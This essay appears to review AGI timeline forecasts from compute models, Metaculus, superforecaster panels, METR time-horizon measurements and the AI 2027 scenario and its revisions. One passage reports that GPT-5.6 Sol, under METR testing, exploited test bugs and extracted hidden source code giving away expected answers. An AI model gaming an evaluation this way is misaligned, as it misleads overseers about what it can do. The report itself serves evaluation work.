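The central assumption of both models, that AI would improve fairly smoothly as companies spent more on computing, has held up well. Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra and Davidson with coming close on the growth of spending and the falling price of computing, when the data-centre boom had hardly begun. No wholly new method of the kind Yudkowsky anticipated has replaced deep learning, but his conclusion that AI would come before the 2050s now looks better than Cotra's median.

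The models' largest error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. They assumed about 1.3-fold a year, but in 2025 John Crox compared their assumptions with measurements from the research group Epoch AI and found that the rate had been about threefold. Developers had also lengthened their training runs each year, which neither model included. Altogether, effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold the models had assumed.

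Cotra had warned readers about this input: "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computing power needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on something so broad. Later work suggested that progress is instead slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and much faster at the frontier. Even a 16-month halving time would have been too slow, as the middle row of the crossing-date table shows.

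The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed in 2022 that Cotra's elaborate model might hinge on one or two inputs she had barely studied, though he was more concerned about hardware. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that the model used fixed numbers instead of ranges for the pace of algorithmic progress and the price of computing. This made the forecast look more certain than it was, with less than a 10% chance given to dates as early as 2030.

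When Crox put Epoch's measurements into Davidson's model, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten presents this as encouraging, because correcting a couple of inputs in a model from 2020 would have produced a forecast like those common today. But 2030 hasn't arrived, so the new date can only be checked against current opinion, which is a much weaker test than checking it against events. Nobody has been able to measure the computing requirement either, and it could still be too high or too low.

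### The two Metaculus questions

Forecasters on Metaculus can use any method, including a compute model, a survey or a hunch, and can change their answer the day a new system comes out. The site has two long-running questions about general AI, which are easy to confuse.

The older of the two, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, opened in January 2020. To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in an old chatbot competition, and score at least 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. It must also do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, a college entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

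*When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* followed in August 2020 and has harder criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions to try to identify the machine. It must also assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, score highly on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and solve interview-level programming problems.

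In July 2023 The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a fall of almost 17 years in the date for weakly general AI. That reading and others, including one from a copy of the general-AI question on the Longterm Wiki, give this history of the median dates:

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | About 2070 | 80,000 Hours |
| About 2022 | October 2042 | – | The Decoder |
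| July 2023 | January 2026 | – | The Decoder |
| About December 2024 | December 2026 | – | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| About October 2025 | October 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | – | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| About June 2026 | June 2028 | – | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

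Much of the early drop in the Metaculus forecast seems to have happened in the spring of 2022, when Google released the language model PaLM and DeepMind released Gato, a single network that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm. The Metaculus crowd therefore reacted months before ChatGPT was released and about a year before machine-learning researchers, whose date didn't move earlier until 2023.

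From 2023, the forecast date for weakly general AI followed a short version of the rolling horizon. It was two and a half years away in July 2023, and two years away in December 2024, October 2025 and June 2026. Over those 35 months, the forecast date moved 29 months later.

The forecasters may have been too optimistic each time, but the criteria are probably part of the explanation. The question resolves only if somebody tests one system on every item, and developers have little reason to bother with a 1984 video game or a chatbot contest last held in 2019, so the forecast date can keep slipping even while AI improves quickly.

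The forecast for general AI also moved later during 2025, then returned most of the way. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and many users found it underwhelming. This may have contributed to the later forecasts, but the timing is the only evidence. The latest median, November 2030, is seven months later than the February 2025 median. The range covering the middle half of the forecast is now March 2028 to October 2036, about three years narrower than before.

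Neither question is about superintelligence. The criteria for general AI are "all completable by at least some humans", so a system could meet them without outperforming the best people at anything. *Forecasting AGI*, a forum post comparing prediction sites, prefers the wording on the rival site Manifold, where the question is about a machine that could in theory perform any intellectual task a human can. That is closer to what most people mean by AGI, but still well short of superintelligence.

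Metaculus asks separately how long superintelligence will take to follow weakly general AI. The median is 28 months, and the middle half of the forecast runs from about eight months to almost ten years. Adding 28 months to September 2027, the site's date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before its date for general AI. Taken literally, these forecasts mean that machines would far surpass people before they could pass the two-hour Turing test and build the model car. The dates probably conflict because different people answered the questions. Only 357 forecasters have given a delay, compared with about 1,900 for general AI, and people who expect a fast takeoff may be more inclined to answer a question about one.

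### Forecasters with a proven record

Anyone can join Metaculus, so its dates are worth comparing with those of forecasters chosen for their accuracy. Two groups of such forecasters made predictions at about the same time and disagreed sharply.

Samotsvety is a small team with outstanding results in forecasting competitions. In September 2022, it put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 32%. Early in 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, it put the chance by 2030 at about 28%, nearly as high as its earlier figure for the full 20 years. The team counted a system as AGI if it could pass a demanding Turing test against a very capable person with access to experts.

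The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists forecast alone and then in teams, with rewards for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. One question was when Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median answers were a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, which puts the 50% point well into the second half of the century.

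Timing explains some of the gap, since the tournament ended a month before ChatGPT appeared. The definitions also differ, and Bostrom might be slow to make such an announcement. But Samotsvety's figure from September 2022 was far higher than the tournament's, so two groups with excellent records disagreed before either had seen ChatGPT. Samotsvety's members had spent more time on AI, which could have made them better informed or more inclined to expect it soon.

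Forecasters in the tournament also predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters expected this in 2035 and the specialists in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025.

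## Longer tasks and the AI 2027 forecasts, 2025 to August 2026

Cotra and Davidson estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need, but neither could measure how close existing systems were to it. In March 2025 METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, proposed a way to do this. It timed people on various tasks and worked out how long a task could be before a given model would probably fail. The resulting chart became famous, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who thought it was how many people first came across the argument that AI will be a big deal.

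### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One task that takes about an hour is to write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing stock trades run 30 times faster. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts as each task's length.

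Each model then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. For OpenAI's o3, h was about 110 minutes. If β is 0.86, the curve gives o3 an 80% chance on tasks of 22 minutes and a 20% chance on tasks of about nine hours. This slope is typical, since the paper's 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons.

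A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which models usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model may do much better or worse on a particular one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

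Horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. But o3 was well above the long-run trend line, which suggested that growth had sped up since 2024.

### The faster trend since 2024

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time over the whole period hardly changed, but the recent ones became shorter:

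| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks raised the scores of recent models and lowered those of old ones. GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214, while the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the change comes from the test rather than the models. Still, growth since 2024 is much faster than the long-run average on both sets of tasks. Epoch AI also found that capability growth sped up in 2024 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and doesn't use human completion times.

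A forum post called *METR time horizons* puts the recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a large share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly.

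That slowdown hadn't appeared by early 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours in February. (METR first reported about 14.5 hours and corrected the figure in March, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.) In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that forecasts made on January 14, when the longest horizon was about five hours, already seemed much too conservative a month later.

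By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged test as nearly saturated. In May an early version of Claude Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours, and METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated this cheating.

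In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's results on a new set of tasks, some much longer, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. However, the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. Even in version 1.1, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks.

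### Extrapolating the trend

The choice between the long-run trend and the recent one makes a large difference. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, these are the dates when the 50% horizon would reach various lengths:

| Task length for a person | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | Early 2027 | Autumn 2026 |
| A working month (167 hours) | Spring 2028 | Spring 2027 |
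| A working year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | Spring 2032 | Late summer 2029 |

The two trends reach week-long tasks about five months apart and ten-year tasks nearly three years apart. The November result fits the four-month trend. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Even the slower trend now reaches them slightly before mid-2028.

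None of these rows gives a date for superintelligence, because a model that can do a year of programming might still be no better than a good programmer. To predict that date, a forecaster also has to estimate how much such models would speed up AI research.

### How AI 2027 turned the trend into dates

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, made that estimate and presented the result as a story. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds enormous data centres and trains a model with 200 times the computing power used for GPT-4. AI takes over the company's coding at the start of 2027, then its research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. (2027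 was the group's most likely year, not its median.)

The date for automated coding came partly from METR's chart. The forecasters extended the 80% horizon along a curve that became steeper over time, until it reached the level they thought automated coding would require. They then estimated how much faster research would go with automated coders, and later with automated researchers. METR's data therefore supports only the forecast up to automated coding. The forecast of a few months from there to superintelligence depends on the estimated speed-up, which nobody could observe in 2025.

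Within months, GPT-5 cast doubt on the curve. It came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. In a discussion on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), one reader noticed that the AI 2027 graph showed four hours by the end of the year and called this strong evidence against the accelerating curve. But the group had drawn the graph incorrectly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated that the 80% horizon had grown at only 66% of the pace on the published graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind it. That is a reasonable defence of the model, though readers had only the graph to judge it by.

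### Grading the 2025 predictions

Lifland and Kokotajlo also checked the scenario's other predictions for 2025 and worked out how fast each quantity had moved compared with the forecast. Some of the results were:

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
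| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |

Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the forecast pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July 2026, and to a range of 70% to 90% in August. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule, including AI assistants that looked impressive in demonstrations but struggled to attract many users. They scored their own predictions, but published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and how they had scored it.

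*AI 2027* came out 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65% of the forecast pace, those 21 months of progress would take 32 months, so coding automation would come at the end of 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. At 75%, the dates would be August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought a constant pace was unrealistic because they expected growth in computing power and the number of researchers to slow. Starting from the 65% pace and adjusting for that slowdown, they estimated mid-2028 for automated coding and mid-2030 for superintelligence.

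### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

In December 2025, the group released the AI Futures Model, which replaced the calculations behind the scenario. Its first major milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The model uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would take, and projects when a company will have that much. It then simulates how automated coding, and later automated research, would speed up further progress.

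At this point, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The group seems to have made the change largely because it now thought AI was helping researchers less than it had believed. Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of how much AI helped researchers in early 2025 by so much that their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario.

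In 2026 the dates moved earlier again:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the April change. They had switched to METR's version 1.1 and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. This led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

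A rough calculation shows which change mattered more to Kokotajlo's forecast. If ten doublings remained, taking 1.5 months off each would bring the date forward by 15 months. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, which saves only another six months. (The two add up to slightly more than the actual change, but the full model is more complicated than a straight extrapolation.)

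The group also gave some weight to evidence other than test results. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had reached an annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers the group respects at AI companies continued to predict automated research even sooner than the group did.

By August the group wanted to depend less on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The group prefers the uplift method. Its simplest version subtracts one from the uplift, so that no speedup counts as zero, and assumes the result doubles at a steady rate.

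Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the uplift from an Automated Coder at 20x. The number therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The result depends a good deal on the starting point, and the evidence about that is poor:

| Current coding uplift | Where the figure comes from | Automated Coder |
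|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4x | Average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | Autumn 2027 |

METR suspects its figure is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study where they might have to work without it. Anthropic's employees are probably biased in the other direction.

The methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. I put less weight on this than on agreement between separate forecasters, because the same three people chose the inputs for every method. The group described its timelines as only slightly shorter than before, and revised them again in November.

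The full August forecasts show that the three mostly disagree about the late years:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 10% dates for an Automated Coder are five months apart, but their 90% dates are forty years apart. Lifland thinks it could come nearly as soon as Kokotajlo thinks it could, but he sees a much larger chance that progress stalls first.

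### Whether the tasks resemble real work

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do a day of someone's job. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and a program can score the answers, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to define. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning also works best on automatically scored tasks, so progress on them may be unusually fast.

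The people METR timed were also new to each project. Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own programming jobs and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer eight hours might take an experienced employee between half an hour and an hour and a half.

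The strongest numbers against METR's chart come from the writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published on how AI performed on their employees' work. The time horizon at 80% success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively, and the forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

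If the gap stays at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would lag behind the tests by only 20 months at the four-month pace, or nearly three years at the seven-month pace. The gap would matter more if real-world horizons are growing more slowly than test horizons, and the evidence on that conflicts. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them about as fast. Naam found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the charts implied. But four months is a short period, and Naam had to estimate the METR horizons from another index because METR hadn't measured them.

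METR's November tests included some work that requires judgement. Models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the best recent models were "borderline above the bar", whereas the best models of a year earlier had been clearly below it. Epoch AI also tried six models on its own work, and Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard it expects of employees. Models seem to be improving at this kind of work, but there are too few measurements to calculate a doubling time.

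Statisticians have also questioned the chart. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that a systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, which is reassuring for anyone forecasting from the chart.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range in 2024 and early 2025, which could explain part of the apparent speed-up. It can't explain all of it, because the longest horizon then grew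 from about one hour to 12 hours in the year to February 2026, doubling every 3.3 months.

### What horizon would be enough

Even a perfect measurement wouldn't show how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. The AI Futures Project says it doesn't know, and that possibly no finite horizon would be enough. Most projects that take people months involve working with colleagues, which METR's tasks don't test. Kokotajlo's change from three years to one rested on his judgement of a single impressive model, and another forecaster could have kept the old figure.

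The group also expects the trend to be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. One argument for this is that people also fail more often at longer tasks. If a model's success rate falls no faster than a person's as tasks get longer, the model can match people at any length, and its horizon relative to them is infinite. A horizon with a constant doubling time would never become infinite, so the doublings would have to speed up. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* treats an infinite horizon as plausible, but warns that the trend in how steeply success rates fall with task length is too noisy to extrapolate with confidence.

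The assumption has a large effect. If the first doubling after February 2026 takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year in late 2027 instead of mid-2028. It becomes infinite in mid-2029, because infinitely many such doublings take only 40 months in total.

METR's data up to March 2025 fit a steady exponential much better than a curve of this kind. The shorter doubling times since 2024 could be the start of an accelerating curve or a single step up to a faster exponential, and a couple of years of data isn't enough to tell which. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can show which of two models is better, but not how many times better. If so, whether progress is "exponential" depends on the unit chosen for the chart.

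### The case for multi-decade timelines

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that AGI is probably still decades away. According to Epoch AI, he and Lifland disagree mainly about how well benchmark scores measure the distance to AGI. Erdil thinks that benchmarks leave out many of the abilities people use at work and that each missing ability may take a long time to develop, so his forecast doesn't depend on slow benchmark progress.

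He also doubts that automated researchers would cause an intelligence explosion, because they would still have to wait for scarce computing power to run their experiments. He argues that computing power can't keep growing at its recent pace either, since the cost would soon become too large a share of the economy. The AI Futures Project also expects growth in computing to slow, but thinks automated research will probably arrive before the slowdown matters much.

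Grading benchmark forecasts can't settle this argument, because in a survey of 421 people who made predictions about AI in 2025, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Measures of usefulness should be more informative, and the results from OpenAI, Google and Epoch AI's own work support Erdil's side. Revenue supports the other side. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, almost twice the survey's median forecast of $16 billion, even though half of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030.

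## The expert panel of 2025 and 2026, and how forecasts scored

Many AI experts share Erdil's view that AGI will take decades. In the spring of 2026, when Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding was mid-2028, the typical member of a standing panel of AI experts expected AGI in 2050, assuming it came this century at all.

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to question the same people every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as the sort of people policymakers would consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

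The panel questions the same experts repeatedly, while the researcher surveys reach a largely different set of people each time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that following the same experts may help to separate real changes of mind from noise.

Murphy and colleagues also try to make participants think harder. Each question comes with background data and exact rules for deciding the answer. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a monthly survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90. The institute bases part of participants' pay on accuracy, using a scoring rule that rewards them for reporting what they believe, though this incentive can do little for a forecast about 2050.

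The weak point is again who took part. The institute's lists for the four groups contained 4,013 names, and 280 people completed at least one survey. Only 57 of the 1,640 people on the industry list did so (3.5%), compared with 11% of the policy researchers. People inside AI companies see new models first, so their opinions would be the most useful. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the people they had set out to survey. This left the main results unchanged, and the four groups differed only slightly. But reweighting can't correct for people who declined because of their opinions.

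### The 2050 forecast

The panel answered its AGI question between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The institute's demanding definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation and requires the system to be on sale and reasonably cheap to run. A system that excelled at mathematics but couldn't do a tax lawyer's job would not qualify, nor would one that a company kept for its own use.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% removes the assumption:

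| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Drawing a straight line between the experts' probabilities for 2050 and 2065 puts their unconditional median at about 2057. The same method gives about a 31% chance of AGI by 2045.

This estimate is rough, because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians and may come from different people. On a panel of three, for example, one member might give AGI a 95% chance this century and name 2080, another might give 80% and 2035, and the third 40% and 2050. Their medians would also be 80% and 2050. But the chance of AGI having arrived would reach 50% soon after 2080 for the first member, some time after 2035 for the second, and never for the third, so the median date would be in the 2080s. The real panel's answers are probably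 less mismatched, since people who doubt that AGI is coming tend to put it late, but calculating the true figure would require the individual answers.

The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier year, 2047. In 2022, the superforecasters in the institute's tournament had given AGI only a 21% chance by 2050. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…* reports another 2022 survey, in which superforecasters working with the company Good Judgment gave it 12% by 2043 and 40% by 2070. The panel's superforecasters now reach 40% in 2047, more than twenty years earlier, though the definitions and many of the people differ.

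LEAP has no earlier date from the experts for comparison, but the Forecasting Research Institute has asked them twice how important AI will be by 2040. They answered on a ten-level scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants changed their answer little or not at all. The institute reports that 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

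Neither of the next two monthly surveys produced a new AGI date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the round that ended on June 10, and the round that ended on July 7 was about benefits. The 2050 forecast therefore predates all AI developments in the second half of 2026.

### Predicting what the panel will say

The experts' forecast of 2050 is for when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, so it reflects their views of both AI and the panel. If experts are slow to accept that a machine has overtaken them, they could reach agreement years after AGI arrives.

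Similar wording caused a dispute in 2025. The first LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The average answer for that scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

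In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal gives an example, slightly adapted here, of how much this could matter. A panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose it anyway. Her best prediction of the share is 0.23 × 90% plus 0.77 × 20%, or 36%, well above her 23%. Few people would do that calculation in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster admitted to having misread the question, and nobody can now tell which question the other respondents were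 answering.

By early December the institute had corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panelists. It defended the question because, although people may argue in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can score the forecasts and pay for accuracy. Ezra Karger, who leads the research, added that the error did not much affect the report's five main findings. That seems fair, although the corrected figure was the one most readers wanted.

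Bouchard's other complaint was that the "slow" scenario isn't slow. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Offering this as the lowest option might push people towards faster forecasts. Connacher Murphy replied that "best match" also covers worlds with less progress, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The programming part looked less far-fetched three months later, when Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours on METR's tests.

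The 2026 AGI question avoids the confusion over vote shares because respondents give the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. Their answers still depend on how the panel would behave, and they have to imagine that the panel exists in 2050.

### How earlier forecasts scored

Experts haven't always underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. By then, AI could write high-school essays but not fold laundry.

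Forecasts from the 2022 tournament did worse. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across all the tournament's questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, where such rules do well.

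The 421 people who made predictions for 2025, around the start of that year, were a very different crowd. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior AI professionals with early dates for human-level AI, recruited through a newsletter and social media. They did well on tests of AI:

| Test | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
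| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

(The starting scores include OpenAI's o3, which came out while the survey was open. Some people answered before that.)

They did less well outside the tests. They underestimated the AI companies' revenue, which grew almost fivefold in a year, and how soon AI could help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

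Critics of the early surveys worried that enthusiasts would give biased dates. On short-term questions about AI, the enthusiasts have so far been the better guides. LEAP's more eminent experts made their first forecasts in the summer of 2025, and Todd, who joined the panel that August, compared many of the panel's answers and his own with what had happened by October 2026:

| Measure | Panel's median forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
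|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (experts) | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 (experts) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for all the leading companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |

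The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives GPT-5.2 a programming score of 33%, not 53%. A reader pointed out in a comment that the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers, and a couple more would change the score a lot. Even at 33%, a model had matched the experts' forecast for the end of 2030 almost as soon as the survey closed.

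The time-horizon forecasts proved wrong even sooner. While panelists were still answering the April–May survey, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Mythos, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. They expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters by 2028. It would reach eight hours in autumn 2026 if it doubled every four months from the May reading, and in early 2027 if it doubled every seven.

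Todd blames his own slow forecasts on two mistakes. In 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the fast trend and the old one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. On a steady exponential trend, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, but forecasters can mistakenly expect the next two points to take as long as the last two.

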